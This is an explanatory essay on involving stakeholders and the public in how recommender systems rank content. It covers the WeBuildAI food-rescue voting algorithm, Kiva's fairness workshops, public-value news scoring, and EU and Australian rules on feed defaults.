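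A company can measure some of these people's interests without talking to them, such as by counting how often each artist is played. Participation gives them a say in decisions the company would otherwise make alone. Suppose X invited cyclists, drivers and people who post road videos to discuss how it recommends clips of strangers. They might change the goal by asking X to protect people who never agreed to be filmed, as well as to interest viewers. They might change the weights so that a complaint from someone in the clip counts more than a viewer's "not interested", or change the evaluation by asking X to check how many people in recommended clips were later harassed. They might also conclude that X should not recommend such clips at all.

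### From consultation to shared power

In participatory design, the people a system will affect help make decisions about it instead of only giving feedback. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, and early projects helped trade unions influence the technology their members worked with. Ekstrand and colleagues describe four levels of participation, and the table shows how they apply to the road clips.

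| Level | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions when asked | X asks cyclists what they think of its plan |
| Involvement | Contribute substantially to decisions | Cyclists help X choose between several plans |
| Participation | Guide the design and even set the agenda | Cyclists raise the problem of harassment and help design a remedy |
| Co-production | Have an equal say over goals and outcomes | X cannot release the system until cyclists agree that it works |

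Ekstrand and colleagues want stakeholders to participate before anyone has decided that a recommender is needed, and to stay involved after its release. They also distinguish participation from user control. For example, a slider lets users adjust their own feeds but doesn't let them help decide which controls the system offers.

Value-sensitive design, a related approach, focuses on the ethical values of the people a system affects, whether or not they use it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions the criticism that this can make a project unmanageably large. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) points out that in one version of value-sensitive design for algorithms, designers still interpret people's opinions and make the trade-offs themselves. Lee and colleagues wanted stakeholders to specify the trade-offs directly, and tried this with a food charity.

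### A model of each participant

412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, finds recipients for food that shops and other donors would otherwise throw away. Volunteers drive the food to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers chose the recipient for each donation, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to suggest fairer matches. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers.

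The project lasted a year and produced models for 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one was a couple who took part together) and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen participants completed every individual session. The researchers selected eight factors from earlier interviews, in which stakeholders had described what they thought a fair match should depend on. These factors included travel time, the poverty rate where the recipient's clients live, the number of clients and the weeks since the last donation.

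Each participant then chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. One recipient might be ten minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, and the other forty minutes away in an area with 50% poverty. Because the recipients differed in several ways at once, the software needed choices over many random combinations to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. It then scored recipients with a weighted sum, as X's formula does with posts. The model assumes that people's judgements vary a little between questions, so a participant will usually, but not always, choose the recipient with the higher score.

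Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor. They then saw graphs of this rule and of the model fitted to their choices, without being told which was which, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. On 50 new pairs, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of participants' answers, compared with 78% for the written rules and 50% for guessing. The test favoured the fitted models because they had been trained on the same kind of question.

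Ten of the fifteen participants chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry preferred his rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions.

### Combining the models in a vote

Unlike the interviews that helped people specify their own Bluesky feeds, this project had to produce one ranking from many people's preferences. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the available recipients. The software combined the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives points for every position. If there are *m* recipients, the one ranked first gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. If some voters count for more than others, the software multiplies their points by their weight:

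**recipient's total = Σ (voter's weight × (m − position in the voter's ranking))**

Suppose a carload of bread could go to a food pantry five minutes away, an after-school club fifteen minutes away, or a shelter thirty minutes away in a much poorer area. The rankings below are invented.

| Voter | Ranking | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Pantry, club, shelter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
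| Recipient representative | Shelter, pantry, club | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Volunteer | Shelter, club, pantry | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **3** | **2** | **4** |
| **Total with weights of 46, 24 and 19** | | **116** | **65** | **86** |

Switching from equal weights to the unequal ones gives the bread to the pantry instead of the shelter, although nobody has changed their mind. With the other two weights fixed, the pantry gets the bread whenever the dispatcher's weight is above 31.

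The unequal weights in the example come from the project, whose participants said how much voting power each group should have. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, whom the example leaves out. Most thought the staff should have the most influence because they understood the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including donors, gave donors the least or joint least.

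The software divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes and each of the eight recipient representatives had three. This affected the balance between fairness and convenience, because the employees' models gave far more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to the other factors, while donors, recipients and volunteers tended to weight most factors about equally.

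The software showed the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each stakeholder group had ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final decision.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation received the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation received them all.

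| Measure | Dispatchers' decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In this simulation, the algorithm distributed food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further. It considered only recipients that were open and handled the type of food being donated. The researchers could not check whether those recipients would have accepted the donations or volunteers would have signed up to deliver them.

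The results also don't show how much participation contributed, because the study included no comparison with an algorithm designed by engineers alone. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had helped recently, so almost any formula that favoured organisations with a long wait would probably have spread the food more evenly. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the participants' algorithm achieved.

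There is better evidence that participation taught the charity things it could use even if it never used the algorithm. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee realised that she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations.

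### What the charity later used

The voting algorithm was still a prototype in 2019. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers use. The tool grew out of work with Lee, the lead researcher on WeBuildAI. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not received a donation for a while. The description does not mention individual models or a vote.

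Distance and time since the last donation are also the two factors the charity's staff had weighted most heavily. The tool does not yet use data on food insecurity because they are missing for some of the places where the platform operates. The explanation is reasonable, but the omission leaves the live ranking without a measure of neighbourhood need, which other participants had considered important. 412 Food Rescue's lead dispatch coordinator says the tool has helped staff send food to newer and underserved organisations, but Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for this.

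### What fairness means at Kiva

Kiva is a US nonprofit through which people lend $25 or more to borrowers with little access to finance. By early 2026, it had lent $2.4 billion to six million borrowers. It recommends loans on its website and by email, so its rankings affect which loans get funded. Most borrowers get their money from a local partner organisation before their loan appears on the site. A fairer ranking would therefore mainly help later borrowers, by giving those partners money for new loans.

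For *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees and found four ways of thinking about fairness. Some wanted the best overall results, which could mean choosing the most beneficial loans or the safest. Others wanted borrowers to have equal opportunities. Some considered how lenders judge who deserves a loan, and some focused on Kiva's duties to the people it serves.

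These ideas can conflict. The most beneficial loans may go to people who are less likely to repay, and lenders who lose money have less to lend again. Equal opportunity is also ambiguous. Women have less access to finance worldwide, but on Kiva their loans are more likely to be funded than men's. More data about lenders' clicks would not settle whether Kiva should promote women's loans to reduce inequality in the world or men's loans to reduce inequality on its site.

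Kiva also cannot avoid the question by leaving the choice to lenders. One employee pointed out that the organisation already decides which loans appear and in what order, so "we are responsible for proper rulemaking".

Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, then held three workshops with nine employees between December 2024 and June 2025. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. The employees discussed how to order search results for a new lender and how to choose loans for emails to existing lenders. For each, they listed what would make the ranking fair, picked the three most important factors and considered how these would affect everyone involved.

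One participant suggested rotating loans around the site, as some farmers' markets rotate vendors between stalls so that everyone gets a turn in the best position. Another suggested asking lenders at the start whether they wanted to choose loans themselves or have Kiva choose for them. Several worried that lenders may prefer loans with a large, clear photograph of someone smiling.

The groups' most popular indicators of fairness were lender conversion and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. Conversion measures how many people become regular lenders, which is close to what commercial platforms call retention. The employees reasoned that returning lenders would fund more borrowers. That is plausible, but if Kiva attracted lenders by showing them more smiling faces, conversion could rise while borrowers with solemn photographs waited longer. One participant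 acknowledged that Kiva could not increase conversion "without privileging some loans over others".

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues propose looking at several indicators together, including funding rates for different groups of borrowers, the emotions conveyed in photographs, the share of lenders who rely on recommendations, and people's own views of whether the system is fair. The researchers plan to build a dashboard that would help staff discuss these measures, but they don't expect staff to agree on a single score. It is too early to know whether borrowers will be treated more fairly as a result.

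### Job seekers, teachers and journalists

Stakeholders can also help design the explanations that accompany a ranking. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout and colleagues (2023) studied how software should explain its matches to candidates, recruiters and companies. They showed participants example explanations, tested whether they understood them, and asked which features they preferred. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, the groups needed very different things. For example, an applicant for a job as a bicycle mechanic might want to know which skill she lacks, while a recruiter with fifty applicants might want an explanation she can read in a few seconds.

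This project produced guidelines and an interview method but no working service. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), Schellingerhout was still planning to find out whether explanations would make a real job recommender more useful and trustworthy. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) extends this kind of research from explanations to fairness, with the aim of turning several groups' experiences into measures of fairness.

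Ekstrand and colleagues describe interviews with schoolteachers who wanted help finding factual texts for their pupils. Ordinary search engines often led them to articles behind paywalls. The teachers wanted a recommender that could find free material suited to the curriculum and to pupils' interests and reading levels. These requirements concern the system's purpose, so engineers would have learned little about them by testing small changes to an existing ranking.

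Other researchers have interviewed journalists about whether news recommenders reflect their professional values. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that engineers can lose important details when they turn such interviews into mathematics. Suppose a journalist says that important stories should be prominent, and an engineer measures importance by the number of outlets covering a story. An exclusive report about a corrupt local official would then get the lowest possible score.

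One remedy is to show the formula to the people it is meant to represent. The journalist could have spotted the mistake about exclusives without training in machine learning. In a 2024 project by Jessie Smith and others, content creators and dating app users discussed fairness measures proposed by designers and tried to formulate their own.

### What large companies had done

Stray and colleagues (2021) reviewed changes that companies had made to promote values such as accuracy, diversity and well-being, and found that the companies had seldom involved users or other stakeholders. Staff typically noticed a problem, trained software to recognise it from labelled examples, and adjusted the ranking. Users supplied some of the labels by answering surveys or reporting posts, but the companies decided what to ask.

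Spotify defined a playlist as fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. This is easy to measure and would probably help some lesser-known musicians. But a musician might care more about whether the playlist reached people who liked her kind of music or brought her any income.

Stray and colleagues argue that this way of working prioritises the problems that company staff and their friends happen to notice, and the staff's own moral views. It is also slow, because each problem needs its own research, data and software. Their review covers only a selection of cases, and companies may have consulted people privately. The review is five years old, but in 2025 Ekstrand and colleagues still considered it rare for users to help design recommenders or decide how to evaluate them.

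### Who is missing

Participation can give a few people influence without representing the rest. All but one of the WeBuildAI participants were white, and fourteen of the sixteen who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the donated food did not take part, and staff from recipient organisations spoke for them. The charity had no contact details for these people, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked to judge the effects on everyone else.

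At Kiva, the researchers relied on employees who knew lenders and borrowers well, as neither group joined the workshops. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from contacting lenders, and involving borrowers around the world would have raised problems of language, logistics and ethics.

These obstacles are real, but WeBuildAI gives a reason to doubt the solution. The charity's staff misjudged what volunteers wanted, even though they dealt with them regularly. Kiva's employees could make similar mistakes about borrowers on another continent. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest working through local organisations in future, or letting people contribute remotely in their own time. For a news feed, a representative sample of the public could score articles, but even a large sample might not include anyone who had been filmed by a stranger.

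### Conflicts and strategic answers

A voting rule always produces a result, but the people who lose may still disagree with it. One volunteer lost some trust in 412 Food Rescue when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it. But eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, often because they had found the decisions difficult themselves.

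All the groups of participants wanted to help poorer areas and avoid long drives, and they disagreed mainly about how to balance the two. Lee and colleagues do not know whether their method would work among people with polarised opinions, such as cyclists and drivers arguing about road tax. They suggest that such groups might need to meet and deliberate as well as vote. Using a hidden formula instead would still favour some people over others, but those who lost out would not be told.

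Participants could also try to manipulate the vote. The head of a small food pantry might always choose the smaller recipient in the hope of getting more food. Lee and colleagues think this would rarely work, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and has only a small influence on each. Their argument is less convincing when people vote for a permanent characteristic such as small size, because this would favour the same organisations every time. The researchers say the question still needs testing in practice.

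### Answers that depend on the question

How people were asked also changed what they appeared to want. One of the charity's employees favoured recipients in poorer areas when she wrote her own rule, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. Other participants found comparing pairs more emotional than writing rules, because they imagined real organisations.

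Using both methods can help people notice and resolve such differences. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, she decided size should not matter, then checked whether she could apply this consistently to new pairs. The employee chose the model built from her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another person in her position could reasonably have kept the rule, since neither method is inherently better at revealing what someone really values.

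*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues more broadly that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice, because people need more expressive ways to take part. Its example is software that assigns pupils to schools. A parent can rank the schools on a list but cannot use the ranking to ask for better schools. Similarly, participants in WeBuildAI could say who should get the bread, but they could not use their models to ask for another refrigerated van. This is a good reason to involve people before researchers have reduced the problem to a list of options.

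### Cost, and the power to say no

Asking people properly how a system should rank things takes time. Participants who completed WeBuildAI attended four or five individual sessions, most about an hour long, to build models with eight factors. X's ranking formula combines about sixty predictions, and few of its users could say how much each should count. Ekstrand and colleagues expect participatory recommenders to start with small services that have a well-defined purpose.

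On the other hand, a fitted model can keep voting on a person's behalf. The 23 models ranked recipients for all 1,760 donations without anyone answering another question. They would need updating as people's views changed, but each decision could take little effort.

Software can also make consultation easier. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a tool in use at 412 Food Rescue that uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments and suggest which donors or recipients staff should contact. On a test set, it found 96% of the problems volunteers had reported, and 71% of the problems it flagged were real. The tool helps staff respond to complaints but does not give volunteers a vote on where food goes.

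Organisations can use low-effort consultation to look accountable while changing nothing. Ekstrand and colleagues report criticism of projects that hold a single workshop to get comments on something designers have already made. Some critics call this "participation-washing". One workshop can still be useful if it changes a decision, so a good check is to ask what the organisation did differently because of it.

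Even a long and careful project may have little effect if the system's owner can ignore it. Commercial platforms need revenue, and they control the data and computers that participants would need to test an alternative. A company could give up some of this power by promising to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation, or by letting participants block a release. Lee and colleagues consider direct participation most suitable where an organisation depends on people's trust and willingness to help. Volunteers who dislike 412 Food Rescue's decisions can stop driving, which gives the charity a reason to listen to them, whereas X needs nothing from the cyclist in the clip.

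## Public consultation and legal requirements

People who don't use X cannot change its settings or answer its surveys, and X is unlikely to invite them to a workshop. They can still influence its feed by answering a representative survey of the public, joining a citizens' panel or voting for a government that regulates feeds.

### Scoring news for public value

Every day, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people about the public value of what they have watched. It turns the answers into a score and gives that score some weight in its recommender. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, want to extend this approach to people outside the audience. They propose asking a nationally representative sample of Australians to rate news stories, including stories they would never have opened. The method has six steps:

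1. The researchers collect every article that News.com.au, a popular commercial news site, publishes in a month.
2. Software measures features of each headline, such as how emotional it is, how unusual its combinations of words are and how much it resembles clickbait. It also checks how often people look up the names in the headline on Wikipedia.
3. The software groups similar articles, and the researchers draw a sample from every group.
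4. Each respondent reads a short explanation of "the public interest", then rates some of these articles for personal interest and public interest. Respondents also answer questions about their own civic outlook.
5. A model learns to predict the ratings from the articles' features and the respondents' outlooks, so it can score articles that nobody has rated.
6. A news recommender uses the scores to re-rank its stories.

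When Meese and Herbertson published the paper, they had almost finished the questionnaire and the collection of articles, but had not yet run the survey. The ratings, the model and the re-ranking were therefore still proposals. NPO's system shows that a broadcaster can use public ratings in a live recommender, but it does not show that the audience is better informed as a result.

The fifth step looks weakest, because the features describe a headline's style and the fame of the people in it more than its subject. A headline about a minister's wedding and one about her expenses could have similar features, and so similar scores, even if nearly every respondent considered the expenses more important. A model that used the meaning of the text would probably do better, and could be trained on the same ratings.

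The researchers also influence the answers, because their questions draw on Australian legislation about which news is valuable. They acknowledge that the method is not wholly "bottom-up". Respondents may also rate whatever sounds worthy highly. Meese and Herbertson reply that this may even help, because they want people to answer as citizens. That is fair if the aim is to learn what people think the country needs to know, but people may not read the stories they rate highly. The paper cites earlier research in which audiences had "limited appetite" for the most extreme versions of recommenders designed around democratic ideals.

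A national average could also give a low rank to stories that matter greatly to a minority. Suppose a tenth of respondents rate a report on wheelchair access at railway stations 5 out of 5 and everyone else rates it 2. Its average is 2.3, so it ranks below a celebrity trial that everyone rates 3. Meese and Herbertson would avoid this by using different scores for groups with different civic outlooks. The report would then rank first for the people who already care about it, but the other nine tenths, whose votes may decide whether the stations get lifts, would still see the trial first.

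### Panels and polls

A deliberative panel gives a cross-section of the public time to learn about a question and discuss it before answering, whereas people who rate headlines answer alone and quickly. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The organisers recruited participants to reflect the populations they came from, gave them briefing materials, arranged small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and surveyed them before and after.

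Meta's forum shows that a platform can organise deliberation among thousands of people. But participants discussed how people should behave in virtual spaces, not how a feed should rank posts, and their conclusions were only advice to the company. A panel on ranking could discuss trade-offs that people can't express by rating a single headline, such as how much relevance viewers should give up to protect people who appear in others' videos.

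Opinion polls are much cheaper, but they reveal less. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

This difference could have several explanations. Algorithmic feeds may serve heavy users especially well. People who dislike these feeds may have cut back, leaving the enthusiasts as the heaviest users. Heavy users may also have formed a habit that they now report as a preference. The poll data are not enough to distinguish between them.

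A regulator also has to decide whether to weight everyone's answers equally or by time spent on social media. If the heaviest users are a fifth of the population, the rest must prefer chronological feeds by about 48% to 21.5% to produce the overall result. Weighting by time would then favour algorithmic feeds only if the heaviest users spent more than about 18 times as long on social media as everyone else. This weighting gives the most influence to the people whose use is most likely to be compulsive, as well as to those with the most at stake.

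The poll is good evidence that many people want each kind of feed, which supports making it easy to choose, but it is weaker evidence for a particular default. Fewer than half of Americans chose the chronological feed, and people who like the idea of one may not enjoy using it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement falls when people get the feeds they claim to prefer. He reasonably asks whether less scrolling would be a bad thing, but long experiments at several platforms also found that people with chronological feeds came back less often.

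### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These are the criteria that matter most in choosing what to show, and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways to rank a feed, it must let users switch between them directly where the feed appears. Small companies are generally exempt.

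The duty does not require platforms to publish exact weights. X could tell Ruth that it considers her past activity and the replies a post is likely to get, without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. The Act doesn't require this option to be chronological or to be the default. The rule limits how a platform uses people's data, but not what the platform optimises for, so a list of the most popular posts in the country could qualify even if the platform measured popularity by counting angry replies.

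The largest services also have wider duties to assess and reduce risks. They must assess how their services, including their recommender systems, could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content or affect fundamental rights, elections, public health and the protection of children. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, such as changing the ranking. These duties can protect people who never use the service, such as the cyclist in the clip.

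The Act gives consultation a smaller role. Its preamble encourages large services to involve users, affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in this work where appropriate, but a preamble does not create duties by itself. These services must publish information about any consultations they hold. The cyclist could use that information to find out whether a company consulted people like her, but she could not make the company consult them.

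### Australia's choice of feed

Australia plans to go further on defaults. In *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced on 8 September 2026 a policy that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could choose a feed that includes personal recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow.

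The government's plan lets users choose their default feed and does not impose a chronological one, although Hutchinson's article describes it as a move to chronological defaults. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts appear, but not the order of their posts. A platform could therefore still put the followed accounts' most provocative posts first.

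However, the new policy is meant to make the user's choice last. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but switch back to recommendations on the next visit. Under the policy, someone who chose followed accounts on Friday should still see them first on Saturday.

The policy is part of the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. The Act passed on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The government has announced a 12-month transition.

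The vote gave the minister power to create the new choice of feed through rules that set which services must offer it and how the controls must work. The communications department has been consulting on those rules. The first published draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), calls such controls "user empowerment tools" and defines them to include control over the kind of content a service recommends. A minister could therefore use the same power to require something more flexible than a switch, such as an editable list of interests. This would help answer an expert objection in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) that an all-or-nothing choice leaves little room for nuanced preferences.

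The draft also shows how hard it is to define a recommender in law. Under its definition, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can use any information associated with a user's account to select material and display it to that user. A list of followed accounts is such information, so read literally, the definition would cover even a purely chronological feed. Parliament later amended the bill, but the final rules will still need to distinguish between using Ruth's list of follows and using all the other information the app holds about her.

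### What Australia's consultations changed

The Australian Government consulted the community, industry and young people between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its later response to a Senate committee. It then allowed two weeks for comments on the draft, and a Senate committee examined the bill in November.

Campaigners had wanted a stricter rule. In April, the Greens, a minor party, introduced a bill that would have made algorithmic feeds opt-in, and credited the campaign group Teach Us Consent and young Australians (The Greens, *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails*, 2026). Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts also thought an opt-in rule would have been better. Wells rejected an opt-in default and told reporters that the decision should belong to users and was "not big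 tech’s choice", according to an Australian Government transcript. The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and the party's amendments included the higher maximum penalty. The law that passed lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

Campaigners therefore probably helped put feed choice on the agenda, and bargaining in Parliament strengthened enforcement, but neither secured the default that campaigners wanted. The public also has no formal role in the risk assessments that companies must carry out. The September draft told companies to identify everyone who might be affected, which could include the cyclist in the clip, but did not tell them to consult her.

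The draft's list of risks is also narrower than the EU's. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the duty was unlikely to cover risks to democracy, elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. A platform might have to consider whether its ranking exposes someone to threats without having to consider whether it rewards political parties for attacking each other.

### Should the law set the default?

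A legal default matters most for people who never choose. Suppose a platform notifies 1,000 users. Of these, 300 choose followed accounts, 200 choose recommendations and 500 close the message without answering. The result depends mainly on how the rules treat those 500:

| Rule for people who do not answer | Followed accounts | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| They keep recommendations | 300 | 700 |
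| They switch to followed accounts | 800 | 200 |
| They must answer, and split like the others | 600 | 400 |

Supporters of an opt-in rule can point out that companies already set a default and have a commercial reason to choose the one that keeps people scrolling. Following an account is also more deliberate than pausing over a video. If Ruth has never asked for clips of angry drivers, it seems reasonable to require an app to get her consent before it studies her behaviour to select them.

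But followed accounts are a poor default for some people and some apps. A new user who follows nobody would see an empty page. Ruth might miss a stranger's excellent repair video, and a new creator would find it harder to reach anyone. If the feed is also chronological, an account that posts forty times a day appears forty times as often as a friend who posts once. In the experiments described earlier, Facebook's chronological feed contained a larger share of untrustworthy posts, and switching off X's algorithm hardly changed people's political views.

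Most of the free-speech objections in Australia concern the wider duty of care. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The law firm Mallesons (2026) also raised the possibility of a chilling effect on speech.

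These worries have some basis. The September draft counted material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children, and people will disagree about whether a podcast attacking gender quotas qualifies. A platform that faces a large fine for showing too much but none for hiding too much has a reason to hide borderline posts. A choice of default feed creates much less of this pressure because nobody has to judge whether a particular post is harmful. It does affect who gets heard, as the company's own default also does.

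The minister's discretion is a more relevant concern. The draft allowed the minister to specify services and tools "by reference to any matter". It required the minister to seek the online safety regulator's advice before adding new categories of harm, but not before choosing the tools. A future minister could use this power to require a control that favours some kinds of content, so the rules need to limit the minister's discretion while keeping some flexibility.

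Companies could follow the rules in ways that defeat their purpose. A pop-up could offer "your personalised experience" in a bright button and "a limited feed" in small grey text, and then, every week, ask everyone who picked the limited feed to reconsider. A platform could also insert "suggested" posts between those from accounts the user follows. Regulators can test for these tactics by checking how many people change their choice after each prompt and how many posts in the followed feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

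On this evidence, requiring platforms to ask users which feed they want and remember the answer is easier to justify than imposing a chronological feed, because people disagree and neither kind of feed is better in every respect. Many users will not answer, so the minister still has to choose a default for them. A trial that randomly assigned these users to one feed or the other would guide that choice better than another opinion poll.
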